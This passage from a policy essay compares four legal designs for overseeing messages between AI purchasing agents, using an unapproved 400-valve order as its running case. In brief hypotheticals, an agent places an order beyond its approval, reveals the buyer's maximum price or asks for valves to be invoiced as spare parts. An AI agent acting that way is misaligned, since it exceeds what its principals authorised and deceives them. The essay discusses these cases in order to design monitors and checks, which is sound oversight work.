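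The rule is also a counterexample to the claim that mandates favour incumbents. Epic, the largest vendor of hospital record systems in the United States, campaigned against the draft in early 2020, mainly on privacy grounds. An interface that lets a patient's data leave one vendor's system helps other companies compete. A mandatory schema for valve orders could also help small suppliers, because a buyer's agent could order from a new supplier without anyone building a special connection.

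The data is less uniform than the interface. A diagnosis in FHIR can be recorded only as text if the shared list has no suitable code. A required field can contain a marker that the information is missing, and doctors' notes pass through the interface as ordinary prose. A system can therefore comply and still return records that another program can't compare. ONC tried to address the gap between formal and real compliance by requiring vendors to test their interfaces in actual use every year and publish the results.

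The health rule is weaker evidence about human oversight than the audit trail is, because its main purpose was to give patients, doctors and app developers access to data, not to let regulators monitor hospitals' software. It shows that a precise mandate can spread a mature format in a few years, but the adoption figures don't measure whether people then supervise anything better.

### Four designs, applied to the valve order

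A mandate could cover every message between agents, only those with serious consequences, or only the records that companies keep. Governments could also leave the standards voluntary and reward companies that follow them. The buying agent's sentence, "Same as last month but double it, and stay under the usual limit", would fare differently under each design:

| Design | What the supplier may do with the sentence | Could a monitor stop the unapproved order before dispatch? |
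|---|---|---|
| Contract for every message | Refuse it | Yes, if the schema has the right fields |
| Contract for consequential acts | Discuss it, but act only on a typed order | Yes, if the schema has the right fields |
| Duty to log only | Act on it and keep a copy | Not by an exact check |
| Voluntary standard with incentives | Act on it, unless the supplier has adopted the standard | Only if both companies have adopted it |

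A universal duty would cover far more than it needs to. Suppose the agents exchange 25 messages to settle an order, and only the order and the payment change anything outside the conversation. The other 23 messages would need declared forms too, including the useful question "Which limit do you mean?" A supplier could comply most easily by using a schema with a single text field. To prevent this, a regulator would have to decide what every kind of message in every trade must contain. Neither American rule was that broad.

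A duty limited to consequential acts avoids most of this. The agents could argue about the limit in any wording, but the supplier could ship only on an order with declared fields for the item, quantity, unit, price, currency, tax and approval. The law would require the fields that the manufacturer's €5,000 rule depends on, but leave the rule itself to the manufacturer. Lawmakers would be wise not to exempt small orders, because an agent could then send two free-text orders for €2,800 each, and the manufacturer's running total would not include either.

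American sales law already has a comparable rule for paper and email. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, courts generally won't enforce a sale of goods for $500 or more without a signed record, or enforce it beyond the quantity in that record. Sellers insist on these records because they could otherwise lose in court, and no official inspects them in advance. A legislature could extend the idea to agents, so that a supplier that shipped 400 valves in response to "double it" would risk having no claim to the price. As the Code provides, the manufacturer would still have to pay for valves it had received and accepted, so the supplier's risk would be greatest before delivery.

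The hard part is defining a consequential act. Payments, binding orders and data deletions fairly clearly qualify. But an agent can also do harm by revealing the manufacturer's maximum price in a friendly message, or by asking the supplier to invoice valves as spare parts. A duty of this kind would miss both, so the manufacturer would still need an AI monitor or a person to read the conversation.

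A duty to log is easier to define, and its value depends heavily on the log's format. If the law followed the general part of Article 12, both companies could store the sentence word for word. An auditor would know what the buying agent wrote but would still have to find out what "the usual limit" meant to each side. If the law followed the audit trail, each company would have to report the order in declared fields by the next morning. The supplier would report 400 valves at €14 with no approval, and the manufacturer could cancel the order if the valves hadn't left the warehouse. A next-morning report would come too late to stop an action that takes effect at once, such as a payment or a deletion.

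Voluntary standards can be nearly compulsory when enough money depends on them. Certification of medical-record software is voluntary, but doctors and hospitals that don't use certified software can lose part of their Medicare payments, so the large vendors seek certification. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill relies on federal contracts in a similar way. A manufacturer that sells pumps to a federal agency might have to use agents that meet NIST's standards, but its valve supplier would not have to unless the manufacturer passed the requirement on. A company that sells nothing to the government could ignore the standards.

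Liability is harder to assign to the right party. The SAFE AI Act would hold a model's developer responsible for unintended harm to third parties, but the developer doesn't write the supplier's order schema or decide who approves purchases. Warner's presumption of compliance would apply to the companies that provide the agents. But if certifiers checked only whether a schema exists, a company with an empty one would have an advantage in court.

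Of the four, a duty for consequential acts fits the valve order best. It puts the check before dispatch, leaves negotiation free, and requires lawmakers to define fields only where money or goods change hands. The health rule suggests waiting until companies already use a common format for the act in question. They don't yet use one for agents' orders in general, but they are much closer to doing so for invoices. Since 2019, EU law has required public bodies to accept electronic invoices that follow EN 16931, the standard that distinguishes prices with and without tax. From July 2030, it will require structured invoices for most sales between businesses in different member states.

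If the manufacturer and supplier are in different EU countries, the invoice for the 400 valves will therefore have declared fields, no matter what their agents write to each other. A government that wanted to go further could require the same fields for price, quantity, unit and tax, plus one for approval, first in orders that agents place for public bodies. It could treat this as a trial, planting some unapproved orders and counting how many the purchasing staff caught, before deciding whether to require the fields of private companies too.
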